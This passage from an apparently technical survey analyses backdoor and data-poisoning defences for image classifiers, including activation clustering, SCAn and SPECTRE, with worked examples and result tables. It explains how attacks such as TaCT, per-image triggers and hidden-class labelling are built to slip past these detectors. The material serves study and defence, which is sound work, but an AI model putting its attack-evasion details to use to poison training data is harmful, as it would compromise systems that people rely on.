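The silhouette score was less reliable. Poisoned classes mostly scored between 0.13 and 0.33 and clean ones never above 0.11, but the poisoned 2s scored 0.10, and the warning signs scored 0.09 whether poisoned or not, though k-means separated the poisoned warning signs from the clean ones perfectly. The score was probably low because the class is varied, with signs for pedestrian crossings, merging lanes and traffic lights. If its clean members lie far from one another, each point's average distance to its own group is large, which lowers the silhouette score even when the split is correct.

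Cluster size can mislead too. The poisoned warning signs split into clusters of 29% and 71%, and the clean 4s split into clusters of 30% and 70%. A defender who allowed for 30% poisoning would have flagged the clean 4s.

### What remains of the plane

The theory assumes that a poisoned sample largely resembles its source class, because the attacker alters only a small part of it. It also assumes that the network still separates the source class from the target class, because the backdoor leaves accuracy on clean images intact. If this resemblance and separation both hold in the last hidden layer, poisoned samples lie near the source class and away from the target class. Chen and colleagues expected no comparable gap between clean members of one class, since training does not push the network to separate them.

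A triggered plane cannot lie exactly where ordinary planes do, because the network calls it a bird. Write $t$ for the average representation of triggered planes, $p$ for that of untouched planes and $b$ for that of birds. The two contributions that Tran and colleagues left mixed in the mean shift are then:

$$t - b = (t - p) + (p - b).$$

The first bracket is the trigger's effect and the second is the ordinary difference between planes and birds. If the trigger adds the same vector to every picture's activations, all of $p-b$ remains in the shift. If the trigger overwrites the content, triggered pictures have the same activations whatever they show, and the trigger's effect cancels the plane's features. With a second source class, such as cars, one could tell these cases apart by dividing the distance between triggered planes and triggered cars by the distance between ordinary planes and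 ordinary cars. A ratio near 1 would mean that the features of the original class remain intact, and a ratio near 0 that they are gone.

Chen and colleagues did not measure this ratio, but one of their experiments could have supplied it. They merged 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with marked 4s, 5s and 6s. They plotted the last-layer activations of this class along three principal directions, together with those of ordinary 4s, 5s and 6s. The poisoned samples lay close to the ordinary members of their source classes, while the 7s, 8s and 9s were much less well separated from one another. Clustering still detected the poisoned samples with 99.9% accuracy, which is evidence against the worry that k-means would split a varied class along its natural divisions.

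The plot supports the theory, but it is a single plot from one small network, with no distances reported. Chen and colleagues also describe the poisoned samples as clustered together, so the trigger may have removed some of the difference between 4s, 5s and 6s.

Their explanation for the merged digits, that the network never had to learn the differences between them, does not hold in general. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) paired the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five, such as planes with dogs and birds with horses, and trained networks on only the five merged labels. Late in training, the representations of each merged class shrank towards a single point, a tendency known as neural collapse. But within each merged class, the two original classes still formed separate clusters, even after 1,000 passes over the data.

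To measure how much survived, they clustered the representations to guess the original ten labels and trained a linear classifier on those guesses. The classifier reached over 93% on the ordinary ten-class test, about what the same architecture achieves when trained with all ten labels. So a network can preserve a distinction that is absent from its training labels. The two results are compatible if such distinctions are small compared with the gaps between labels, as Yang, Steinhardt and Hu's distance measurements suggest. Planes and dogs also have far less in common than 7s and 9s.

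### Later evidence of the source class

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, compared the same pictures with and without the trigger. In one neuron of the penultimate layer, the trigger shifted the activations markedly in a backdoored network and hardly at all in a clean one. They then tried to undo the shift to see whether the original label came back.

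Li and colleagues' correction uses batch normalisation, a step in many networks that subtracts a stored mean from each activation and divides by a stored spread. They estimated the trigger from the network itself and added it to a small set of clean pictures. They then adjusted the stored means and spreads until the distribution of activations for the altered pictures matched that for the clean ones. They did not change the trained weights.

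With a small patch as the trigger, the share of triggered CIFAR-10 pictures that received their true label rose from 4% to 88%, compared with about 90% accuracy on clean pictures. For five other triggers, also with a single target label, the share reached between 84% and 89%. It reached 63% when the trigger was a picture blended over the whole image, and only 34% when it was a wave pattern over the whole image. With the wave pattern, fewer than 2% of the pictures still received the target label, and about two thirds received some other wrong label.

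Shifting and rescaling activations cannot create information about a picture, so a recovered label means that the activations still contained information about the original class. For most triggers, that information survives somewhere in the network, though a trigger that covers the whole picture can destroy much of it (unless the estimated trigger was poor). The result is weaker evidence about the last hidden layer, because Li and colleagues corrected every normalisation layer, so the later layers received activations that were already repaired. A small patch also leaves most of a picture untouched in the early layers. To test the last hidden layer, they would have had to correct it on its own.

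Theoretical models do not settle the matter either, because they tend to assume that triggered inputs keep traces of their original class. Li and colleagues prove, for a network with one hidden layer and two classes, that the correction steadily improves accuracy on the original class. In their model, a triggered input is the average of the source class plus a fixed vector, so the source content survives by construction.

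Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, make a similar assumption for a linear classifier. They treat a triggered sample as a source-class sample plus a pattern and argue that it lies outside the span of the target class, which is the set of points reachable by scaling and adding clean target samples. In this model the source-class sample already lies outside the span, so the gap doesn't depend on anything special about the pattern. This is a version of the source-class theory, but the exact claim fails when a class has many more samples than dimensions. For example, five thousand birds would normally span all of a 512-dimensional space. It could still be true that birds vary little in the directions that separate them from planes.

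One measurement is evidence against strong traces of the original class. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) tracks, layer by layer, how closely a sample's features align with the target class average. In the second half of the network, clean target samples approached that average earlier than poisoned ones did, but for a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, the two groups looked similar by the last feature layer. If a poisoned plane image still had strong plane features there, one would expect it to align less well than the clean target samples.

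The result doesn't rule out a gap, because cosine similarity compares only directions, and two points can be equally similar to an average while lying far apart. But it suggests that the trace of the original class weakens in deeper layers in at least some attacks. Tang and colleagues also concluded that the trigger outweighs the source content in ordinary backdoors. So the evidence for a strong trace of the original class is good for the earlier layers and weak for the last one.

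### A cluster is not a trigger

Two well-separated clusters under one label show that the class has two parts, but clean classes often have two parts as well. The clean 4s split 30 to 70, and the merged classes of Yang, Steinhardt and Hu each contained two clusters without any attack.

Reclassification goes further, because it checks whether the removed samples fit their label. When one cluster of clean 5s was left out of training, the new network labelled only 57% of the 5s in it correctly, presumably because the cluster held a style of 5 that the rest of the class did not cover. The cluster still passed the test, since the network did not assign many of its 5s to any single other digit. However, the test detects wrong labels, whatever their cause. Stop signs mislabelled "speed limit" by careless annotators would produce the same result as stop signs that an attacker had stickered and relabelled.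 If an attacker instead added a trigger to correctly labelled pictures, the new network would tend to confirm the given label and the test would find nothing wrong.

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no test can avoid this kind of ambiguity. A trigger is a pattern that occurs in some pictures and predicts a label, which is also true of a background or a pair of antlers. The hats they pasted into pictures could pass for a natural feature, and they cite earlier work in which adding antlers to other CIFAR-10 pictures made networks more likely to classify them as deer. Without further assumptions, finding the trigger is the same task as finding features in general.

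This argument is about datasets, and it doesn't imply that triggers and natural features always look alike in practice. A defender may know that no clean photograph has the same odd square in the same corner, but they learn that by looking at the pictures and couldn't learn it from the clusters alone.

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set, instead of assuming latent separability. They define a feature's strength as how much one more training example with that feature raises the network's margin on other examples that have it. They reason that a natural feature stronger than the planted one would itself make a better trigger, and a defence would have no grounds for picking out the planted one.

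To apply this, they estimated from their many trained networks how much each training example influences the others. They looked for groups of examples that strongly reinforce one another and deleted the most suspicious 10% of the data, or 20% in one case. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on triggered pictures after retraining was between 83% and 85%. Activation clustering did far worse on the same attacks. It changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in the four with mislabelled pictures, leaving it between 11% and 49%, and added between 2 and 9 points in the four with correctly labelled pictures. The near-perfect separation on MNIST evidently does not carry over to every dataset and network. CIFAR-10 classes are more varied than handwritten digits, and k-means with two clusters may have just divided the clean pictures.

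The new assumption can fail as well. In one attack that poisoned 5% of the data, networks trained on half of the training set had already learned the trigger fully, so additional poisoned examples made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Khaddaj and colleagues had to train on smaller subsets, 30% of the data, for the trigger to stand out. Their method also deletes its quota of examples even when the data contains no poison. In these experiments, the deletions lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

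Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2026), in *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and Its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, describe an attack that uses no trigger. The attacker takes a category that the classifier is not supposed to know and labels all its training pictures as one of the known classes, so the network learns to treat the unknown category as a variety of the known one. An attacker might use this to make an access-control system accept a kind of person or object that it should reject. On CIFAR-10, with one class hidden and nine declared, the networks gave the target label to 93.4% of new pictures from the hidden class. Accuracy on the declared classes was 93.0%, against 93.5% for clean networks. On ten classes of Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the attack's success rate was 77.2%.

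Yang, Miller and Kesidis tested two existing detectors that inspect a trained network for signs of a backdoor. One searches for a small pattern that sends pictures to a given class, and the other looks for a class that the network can favour by an unusually wide margin. On CIFAR-10 these detectors scored 0.60 and 0.58, where 1 is perfect detection. A detector made for the purpose, which searches for inputs that the network classifies confidently although their representations resemble no known class, scored 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on Tiny ImageNet. These scores are rough, since each rests on only ten clean networks for comparison. Yang, Miller and Kesidis did not try activation clustering, because their defender has no access to the training data. They note that one cannot tell from a cluster alone whether a subgroup is a legitimate part of its class or mislabelled.

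The tests of Chen and colleagues would probably miss cats hidden under the label "dog" in CIFAR-10. The cats would make up 5,000 of the 10,000 pictures in the dog class, and the size test treats such an even split as a sign of clean data. In the reclassification test, the new network would have no label for cats and would probably call many of them dogs, which is the label they already have. If planes were hidden under the label "frog" instead, the new network would more likely answer "bird" or "ship", so the test would flag them but name the wrong source class.

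The silhouette score might well be high, as it might be for any class made of two distinct categories. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu did the same thing as hiding cats in the dog class when they merged planes with dogs to study ordinary training. The pictures and labels could be identical whether someone wanted to deceive the classifier or only to broaden a category, and a network trained on them would develop the same clusters either way.

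## TaCT and SCAn: the target class as a mixture

Activation clustering is based on the idea that a triggered picture keeps the features of its source class. Tang and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that in an ordinary backdoor the trigger dominates the rest of the picture, which makes poisoned samples easy to cluster. They built an attack in which the trigger no longer dominates, and then a detector that still finds the poisoned samples by learning from the other classes how much variation is normal.

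### How much the trigger decides

Tang and colleagues' main dataset was GTSRB, which has 39,209 training pictures of traffic signs in 43 classes. They poisoned it with varying numbers of pictures from one to ten source classes, and pasted the trigger onto random images that belonged to no class. Each result is an average over five runs.

| Source classes | Poisoned pictures | Target label, triggered signs from all classes | Target label, trigger on images of no class |
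|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 54.6% | 98.7% |
| 1 | 2,000 | 67.1% | 100% |
| 2 | 400 | 69.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 83.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 95.8% | 100% |

Increasing the number of poisoned pictures from 200 to 2,000, all from the same class, raised the rate across all classes by 12.5 points. Taking the 2,000 pictures from ten classes raised it by 41.2 points. The trigger worked almost every time on pictures without a sign. Tang and colleagues infer that the network recognises the trigger separately from the sign and can assign the label from the trigger alone.

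But the sign must still affect the prediction, or all the triggered signs would have gone to the target class. The trigger could produce both findings by adding a fixed amount to the target class's score. A triggered sign would then get the target label only if this amount exceeded the margin by which the sign's own content favours another class. An image with no recognisable content has almost no such margin. Poisoned samples would force the network to make the added amount larger than the margins of every class they come from, whether that is one class or ten.

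Tang and colleagues also plotted representations along their top two principal directions. In a clean network, triggered signs from two source classes were easy to tell apart from each other and from real members of the target class. In the backdoored network, the two triggered groups partly overlapped but stayed separate from the real members.

This is compatible with the evidence for leftover source features. The overlap was only partial, and triggered signs from two classes can be close together relative to their distance from the target class yet still differ in directions the plot omits. The task also matters, since Chen and colleagues' digit attack worked only if the network kept track of the original digit. With a single target label, the trigger probably causes most of the mean shift and the source content some of it, but Tang and colleagues don't report the distances needed to measure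 each contribution.

### A trigger that works on one class only

Their targeted contamination attack (TaCT) makes the trigger work on one source class and fail on the others. The attacker adds the usual poisoned samples from the source class, along with triggered samples from a few other classes that keep their correct labels. In their example, a trigger makes a face recognition system identify a crooked system administrator as the chief executive but has no effect on anyone else. If the network identified every triggered face as the chief executive, it would get the correctly labelled triggered samples wrong, so the network has to respond to the trigger and the face together. Later attacks also use correctly labelled triggered samples, but without singling out a source class.

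The attack needs very few of these samples. With 2% of the training set mislabelled and another 0.1% (about 40 pictures on GTSRB) triggered but correctly labelled, the network gave the target label to 97.0% of triggered signs from the source class and 12.1% of those from other classes. Without the correctly labelled samples, poisoning 1.5% or 2.5% of the data from one source class redirected 59.9% and 63.2% of triggered signs from all classes, so the 40 pictures cut the trigger's reach by about four fifths. With 1% correctly labelled triggered samples, the rate was 4.7% outside the source class and 98.0% within it.

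TaCT also changed the representations. In the plot for an ordinary backdoor, poisoned and clean signs in the target class formed separate groups, but under TaCT they mixed. On the fixed-amount account, this may be because the trigger can no longer add a huge amount to the target's score without also pushing the correctly labelled signs that carry it into the target class. Poisoned samples then overshoot less, and their label depends more on features they share with ordinary signs.

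However, the new rule doesn't force the network to put the two groups in the same place. The network could instead learn a feature for "this sign with this trigger" and give it its own direction, perhaps one that doesn't affect the output. The mixing of the groups is therefore an empirical finding, and the plot shows it in only two of the 512 dimensions.

TaCT was enough to defeat activation clustering. Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 backdoored networks on GTSRB, covering every target class, and measured how many clean classes a detector flagged with its threshold set to catch 95% of the poisoned ones. Activation clustering flagged 0% with ordinary backdoors and 77.5% with TaCT. On CIFAR-10 the rate rose from 0% to 21.1%. They wrote that spectral signatures also fail against TaCT because the method is a special version of activation clustering, but left out the results for lack of space.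 That description isn't quite right, since spectral signatures rank samples by an outlier score and involve no clustering. When Qi and colleagues ran spectral signatures against TaCT on CIFAR-10, the method removed 62.9% of the poisoned samples, but the attack success rate after retraining was still 96.4%.

### Borrowing the variation of other classes

Spectral signatures and activation clustering analyse one class at a time, so they can't determine whether a wide spread in some direction is normal. The statistical contamination analyser (SCAn) of Tang and colleagues uses the other classes to estimate what spread is normal.

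SCAn treats a representation as the sum $r = \mu_t + \varepsilon$ of an identity $\mu_t$, shared by every member of class $t$, and a variation $\varepsilon$ that differs from picture to picture. In face recognition, the identity would be the person and the variation would be pose, lighting or a smile. The crucial assumption is that $\varepsilon$ follows the same distribution in every class. A clean class is then a single cloud around one centre, and a poisoned class is a mixture of two clouds of the same shape, centred on $\mu_1$ for clean samples and $\mu_2$ for poisoned ones.

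The procedure has six steps.

1. Record the penultimate-layer representations of the training set and of a small set of pictures known to be clean.
2. From the clean set, estimate $S_\mu$, the covariance of the class centres, and $S_\varepsilon$, the covariance of pictures around their own centre.
3. Estimate the centre of each class in the training set.
4. Split the samples of each class into two groups, with a centre for each group and the spread $S_\varepsilon$ for both.
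5. Measure how much better two centres fit the class than one.
6. Flag any class where the improvement is far out of line with the other classes.

Step 2 uses expectation-maximisation to estimate quantities that cannot be observed directly. Starting from a guess of the two covariance matrices, it works out the most likely centre of each class and the variation left over in each picture. It then recomputes the matrices and repeats the process until they settle. The estimated centre is the class average, pulled slightly towards the average of all classes. For example, if centres in one dimension have a variance of 4 and pictures vary around them with a variance of 1, the estimated centre of a class with nine pictures lies 36/37 of the way from the overall average to the class average.

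Step 4 resembles k-means, except that it measures distance in units of $S_\varepsilon$. A difference along a direction in which every class varies a lot counts for little, and the same difference along a quiet direction counts for a lot. Step 5 is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. For Gaussian clouds it comes down to a sum of squared distances:

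$$J = \sum_{r}\Big[(r-\mu_t)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_{j})^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_{j})\Big],$$

where $\mu_j$ is the centre of the group that contains $r$. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, simplified this to

$$J = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,D^2, \qquad D^2 = (\mu_1-\mu_2)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(\mu_1-\mu_2).$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the group sizes, and $D$ is the distance between the group centres in units of the shared variation. So $J$ grows with both $D$ and the number of poisoned samples.

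### Four points, split two ways

In the introduction's four-point example, the clean samples are at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and the poisoned ones are at (0, 1) and (10, 1), so the tightest groups mix clean and poisoned samples. Suppose that clean pictures from other classes vary around their centres with a standard deviation of 5 along the first coordinate and 0.1 along the second.

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation moves the clean points to (0, 0) and (2, 0) and the poisoned points to (0, 10) and (2, 10). Suppose the random start in step 4 puts (2, 10) in one group and the other three points in the other. The centres are then (2, 10) and (0.67, 3.33). The point (0, 10) is 2 units from the first centre and 6.7 from the second, so it joins the first group. The new centres are (1, 10) and (1, 0). No other point changes groups, so the procedure ends with the poisoned points in one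 group and the clean points in the other.

For this split $J$ is (2 × 2 / 4) × 10² = 100. For the split into left and right it is only 2² = 4. Without the rescaling the figures would be 1 and 100, the wrong way round. (Had the random start happened to be the left and right pairs, the procedure would have stayed there, so one would want to try several starts.)

Four points are too few to show how $J$ behaves in a clean class. Step 4 always returns two groups, as k-means does, and two centres always fit better than one. If a clean class is a Gaussian cloud, cutting it through the middle gives halves whose centres are 1.6 standard deviations apart. $J$ is then about 0.64 times the number of pictures, or about 3,200 for a class of 5,000. Step 6 therefore compares classes with one another. It divides the distance between each class's $J$ and the median $J$ by the typical distance, and flags classes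 that score above about 7.4. This works only if most classes are clean.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how far away the poisoned samples must be. With 250 of them among 5,000 clean ones, splitting off the poisoned group beats cutting the clean cloud in half once $D$ exceeds about 3.7. The threshold is about 4.7 with 150 poisoned samples and 3.5 with 300. These estimates assume ideal clouds, but Qi and colleagues found that SCAn's results also depended steeply on the number of poisoned samples in practice. Against a trigger blended over the whole image, SCAn removed none of 150 poisoned samples and 94.7% of 300.

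### Detection results and clean data

SCAn flagged 0.15% of clean GTSRB classes in the test where activation clustering flagged 77.5%, and it flagged no clean classes on CIFAR-10. It can also check pictures one at a time as they reach a trained classifier, but Tang and colleagues estimate that it needs about 50 triggered pictures to become reliable. Ma and colleagues object that an attacker may have fooled an authentication system dozens of times by then.

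Later tests by other groups disagree about how well SCAn works. In *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023), SCAn found 100% of TaCT's poisoned samples with no false alarms on two classifiers, whose clean accuracies were 93% and 55%. Spectral signatures found 29.8% and 15.5%. Activation clustering found none, but it also missed every poisoned sample of an ordinary BadNets attack in the same test, so its failure is weak evidence about TaCT. *PiDAn* (2022), which proposes a competing method, found that SCAn caught around 60% of poisoned samples and wrongly flagged around 40% of clean ones. SCAn usually identified the poisoned class but also flagged many clean classes, and it took 11.2 hours on the full ImageNet training set.

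SCAn needs clean data, because poisoned samples in step 2 would distort the estimate of normal variation. Tang and colleagues started with a clean set equal to 10% of the training data and found that 0.3% was still enough. For a dataset the size of GTSRB, 0.3% would be 118 signs, fewer than three per class, whereas the covariance matrix of a 512-number representation has 131,328 distinct entries. Since so small a sample can be enough, SCAn seems to need only a crude estimate of $S_\varepsilon$ when the poison is as plentiful as the 2% they used. The method still worked when up to 17% of the pictures in each class of the supposedly clean set were poisoned. With 1% clean data, it began to miss poisoned classes once the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target.

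An attacker who knew $S_\varepsilon$ might design poisoned samples to fit inside the normal variation. To test whether an attacker could guess it, Tang and colleagues trained 100 networks on the same data, changing only the random starting weights. The difference between two such networks' matrices was typically about as large as the matrices themselves. They also ran a search that repeatedly adjusted the trigger to lower the target class's score. It ran for 10,000 rounds, taking a month on two graphics processors, and made no progress. These tests rule out one way of copying the matrix and one search method. An attacker doesn't need to know $S_\varepsilon$ if some other change to the data brings the groups together.

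### When classes don't vary alike

Shared variation is plausible for faces, since anyone can smile or turn their head, and for traffic signs, whose lighting and angle differ between pictures. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) doubts that it holds in general. Spread wings, for example, are a source of variation among birds but not among trucks. In Tran and colleagues' networks, the largest variance was 285 among clean birds and 207 among clean cats, but these figures came from different networks, so they are only loosely comparable.

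If a class varies more than the others, SCAn can mistake it for a mixture. Suppose a clean class of 5,000 samples has four times the shared variance along one direction. Splitting it in half along that direction gives a $J$ of about 12,700, the same as 250 poisoned samples would produce if they lay 7.3 standard deviations from the clean ones. Tang and colleagues saw a mild case of this in MegaFace, a large collection of face photographs, where classes for people with both baby and adult pictures scored higher than other clean classes but well below the poisoned ones. SCAn's good results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also suggest that it can tolerate a fair amount of unequal variation when there are enough poisoned samples.

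The poisoned group can also break the assumption. SCAn gives it the same spread as the clean group, which makes sense if one trigger shifts every picture's features the same way. Ma and colleagues tested SCAn against an attack in which each picture has its own trigger, and its F1 score for identifying poisoned classes fell from 96.2% to 36.9% on GTSRB and from 91.4% to 47.1% on CIFAR-10. They also found that about 60% of features failed a test for a normal distribution. That alone is unlikely to explain the fall, because earlier work they cite shows that network features often aren't normally distributed, and SCAn had done well on ordinary triggers.

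The change in spread is a more likely cause. The detector of Ma and colleagues uses pairwise products of activations, which reflect a group's spread as well as its centre, and it scored 91.1% on GTSRB and 90.9% on CIFAR-10. When they replaced its test for poisoned classes with one based on the distance between two Gaussian clouds, the scores fell to 75.0% and 15.4%. In this attack, though, the adversary trains the trigger generator together with the classifier, which is impossible for an adversary who can only poison the data. Qi and colleagues tested attacks that only poison the data, and SCAn removed 62.9% of the poisoned samples with image-specific triggers when there were 150 of them and 96.3% when there were 300.

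*SCR* (2026) models each class separately instead of pooling variation across classes as SCAn does. It reconstructs each sample from trusted clean samples of its own class and examines the residual, the part the reconstruction doesn't explain. In a case study on CIFAR-10, poisoned and clean samples overlapped in the original representation and separated more clearly in the residuals. This evidence is a plot of one attack. SCR also requires clean examples of each class, while SCAn can use fewer by pooling them.

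### The gap that TaCT leaves

SCAn's success against TaCT shows that the two groups don't coincide, even if the two-dimensional plot suggests they do. Qi and colleagues make this point and also trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned samples and 150 correctly labelled triggered ones, using standard data augmentation (random flips and crops). In their t-SNE plot, the poisoned samples formed a visibly separate group.

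TaCT had a silhouette score of 0.29, against 0.47 for an ordinary BadNets attack. TaCT may therefore reduce the separation between triggered and clean inputs, but a trigger blended over the whole picture scored 0.26 without the correctly labelled triggered samples that TaCT adds. SCAn removed all of TaCT's poisoned samples and 4.9% of the clean ones, and the attack success rate after retraining was 0.5%. Activation clustering removed an average of 33.1% of the poisoned samples over three runs, which would fit success in one run and failure in the other two.

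Augmentation may have restored the separation that Tang and colleagues had removed, but the two plots also differ in dataset, network, number of poisoned samples and plotting method. Qi and colleagues report that augmentation can change how well a defence works, so for each defence they gave the better of the results with and without it. A defender who has to choose one in advance may do worse.

On GTSRB, Qi and colleagues found that SCAn removed none of TaCT's poisoned samples, even though they set a lower threshold for flagging classes than Tang and colleagues, who invented SCAn. Qi and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of the data, about 118 signs, whereas Tang and colleagues used 800. For a class of average size, with 912 clean signs, that makes $J$ about a quarter as large at the same distance. GTSRB's classes also vary widely in size, and $J$ grows with class size even in clean classes, so a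 modest excess is hard to notice. Spectral signatures removed 97.5% of the same poisoned samples. This was partly because the method deleted a lot of data, including 17.8% of the clean samples, but such a high removal rate still means that most of the poisoned signs lay towards the edge of their class.

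## SPECTRE: finding a small shift under larger natural variation

SCAn estimates normal variation from the other classes, so it needs some clean pictures and classes that vary in similar ways. Hayase, Kong, Somani and Oh tried to estimate it from the suspect class itself, including its poisoned samples. Their defence, *SPECTRE*, is meant for attacks with so few poisoned samples that the principal direction of the class is largely unrelated to the trigger.

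The spectral signature method of Tran and colleagues fails on such attacks. When Hayase and colleagues labelled 125 truck images with a one-pixel trigger as "deer", the attack succeeded 63% of the time, and the method removed none of the 125 images.

The gap had not disappeared in such cases. For an attack with 250 poisoned samples, Hayase and colleagues plotted the class along its two leading principal directions, where the poisoned samples were indistinguishable from the clean ones. They then used their knowledge of which samples were poisoned to find the plane that best separated the groups. The groups stood apart there, but the class as a whole varied much less in that plane, so a search for large variance would miss it. (These representations come from the second-to-last residual block and have 4,096 numbers each, so the results concern a layer shortly before the last hidden one.)

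### Whitening in two dimensions

Suppose a class has 980 clean samples centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 10 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The other 20 samples are poisoned and all lie at (0, 10). The covariance formula for a mean shift gives the whole class a variance of 98 along the first coordinate and 2.94 along the second.

The spectral method therefore scores samples along the first coordinate. Every poisoned sample is at 0 on that coordinate, which is the class mean, so it gets the lowest possible score. The 30 highest-scoring samples are all clean, and deleting them raises the poisoned share from 2% to 2.06%.

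Whitening rescales the data so that clean samples vary equally in all directions. Here it divides the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 1. The poisoned samples stay at (0, 10). The class now has a variance of 0.98 along the first coordinate and 2.94 along the second, so the principal direction points toward the poisoned samples. Each poisoned sample scores 96. If the clean samples are Gaussian, hardly any would score above 16, and the top 30 would include all 20 poisoned samples.

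This calculation used the standard deviations of the clean samples, which a defender doesn't know. If the defender whitens with the covariance of the whole class, both variances become exactly 1 and no direction stands out. The poisoned samples inflate that covariance, so they now lie 5.7 units from the mean. Moving them farther out would help the defender only up to a point, because at a poisoned share of $\varepsilon$ their squared distance can't exceed $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, or 49 here.

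A distance of 5.7 still stands out in two dimensions. But in 100 dimensions, a clean Gaussian sample has a squared distance of about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the poisoned samples varied like clean ones in the other 99 directions, the shift would add only about 33 to the squared distance, and the two groups would overlap.

### Estimating clean variation from a poisoned class

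SPECTRE uses the estimator from *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*, which assumes that the clean data are Gaussian.

1. Pair up the samples, subtract one of each pair from the other and divide by √2. This cancels the unknown mean and preserves the covariance.
2. Compute the covariance of the differences, and delete any that lie implausibly far out.
3. Among quadratic functions of the data, find the one whose variance most exceeds what a Gaussian with that covariance would produce.
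4. If the excess is small, accept the covariance. Otherwise delete the samples with extreme values of that function and return to step 2.
5. Whiten the original samples with the result, then estimate their mean by a similar filter.

The quadratic functions matter because variance alone can't show that something is wrong. In the example, a variance of 2.94 along the second coordinate would be ordinary for some other class. But after scaling to unit variance, a Gaussian coordinate has an average fourth power of 3, while this one has about 22 because 20 samples lie far from the rest. Removing them brings the variance back to 1.

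The theory behind the estimator requires the number of samples to grow with $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of poisoned samples. For 4,096 dimensions and 5% poisoning, that is 6.7 billion samples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000. Hayase and colleagues therefore first project the representations onto the top $k$ principal directions. Even with $k$ = 20 the formula gives 160,000, so the evidence that the method works in practice has to come from experiments.

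If $k$ is too small, the projection can discard the direction that separates poisoned samples from clean ones. If it is too large, the projection includes directions in which clean data are far from Gaussian, and the estimator fails. One attack required at most 55 dimensions and another at least 85, so SPECTRE tries many values. For each one, it deletes the suspected samples, whitens the whole class with the covariance of the remaining samples and computes the average outlier score. It then uses the $k$ with the highest average, since poisoned samples should stand out most when the remaining samples are clean. Across the attacks, this removed 98.2% of poisoned samples on average and 87.1% in the worst case. With $k$ fixed at 100, the figures were 86.8% and 4%.

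### A score that combines directions

After whitening, a defender could score samples by their distance from the centre, which treats all directions equally, or by their position along the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues use the quantum-entropy score, which lies between the two. Let $h$ be a whitened representation, $v_j$ the principal directions of the whitened class and $\lambda_j$ the variances along them, with $\lambda_1$ the largest. The score is

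$$\tau(h)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,(v_j\cdot h)^2}{\sum_j w_j},\qquad w_j=\exp\!\Big(\alpha\,\frac{\lambda_j-1}{\lambda_1-1}\Big).$$

The name comes from the optimisation problem that these weights solve, which involves a quantum version of entropy. Clean data have a variance of 1 in every direction after whitening, so $\lambda_j - 1$ is the excess variance in direction $j$. With $\alpha = 0$, all weights are equal and the score is the squared distance divided by $k$. As $\alpha$ grows, the score depends more on the top direction. Hayase and colleagues chose $\alpha = 4$, which gives the top direction a weight of about 55, a direction with half as much excess a weight of 7.4, and one with no excess a weight of 1.

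SPECTRE tested the score on single-pixel attacks and on attacks that give different groups of poisoned samples different pixels, then apply all the pixels together at test time. Splitting the trigger this way spreads the signature over several weaker directions. The table gives the number of poisoned samples that each score missed.

| Attack | Poisoned samples | Missed, distance | Missed, α = 4 | Missed, top direction |
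|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| Two pixels | 250 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| Three pixels | 62 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

The top direction did worst on the one-pixel attack, which has the strongest signature. After whitening, the poisoned samples in that attack varied widely along many directions, and the top direction was 36 degrees away from the mean shift. In the attack with 62 samples, one direction contained nearly all the useful information, and distance diluted it by including the other directions.

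### Detection with few poisoned samples

The main experiments poisoned CIFAR-10 with images of trucks labelled "deer", using pixels or a faint wave pattern as triggers. A further set used correctly labelled images of deer, altered to make them hard to classify without the trigger. Each method deleted 1.5 times as many samples as were poisoned.

| Trigger | Poisoned samples | Attack success rate, no defence | Removed, spectral signatures | Removed, clustering | Removed, SPECTRE |
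|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99.0% | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| One wave | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 151 | 493 |
| One wave | 125 | 91.2% | 0 | 16 | 123 |
| Patch on altered deer | 125 | 84.3% | 1 | 17 | 125 |

Clustering did badly even though Hayase and colleagues specified which of its two clusters held more poison. In the wave attack, spectral signatures caught 19 poisoned samples, fewer than the roughly 68 that random deletion would have caught. This fits the two-dimensional example, where the poisoned samples lie near the middle of the principal direction and are removed last.

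For the pixel and wave attacks on this pair of classes, retraining after SPECTRE's deletions reduced every attack success rate above 10% to at most 0.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but most of the differences here are large.

### Why the robust step matters

Hayase and colleagues also ran SPECTRE without whitening, and with whitening based on the ordinary covariance of the class.

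| Trigger | Poisoned samples | Removed, no whitening | Removed, ordinary covariance | Removed, robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 153 | 336 | 490 |
| One wave | 500 | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Two waves | 500 | 457 | 407 | 493 |
| Two waves | 125 | 0 | 0 | 124 |
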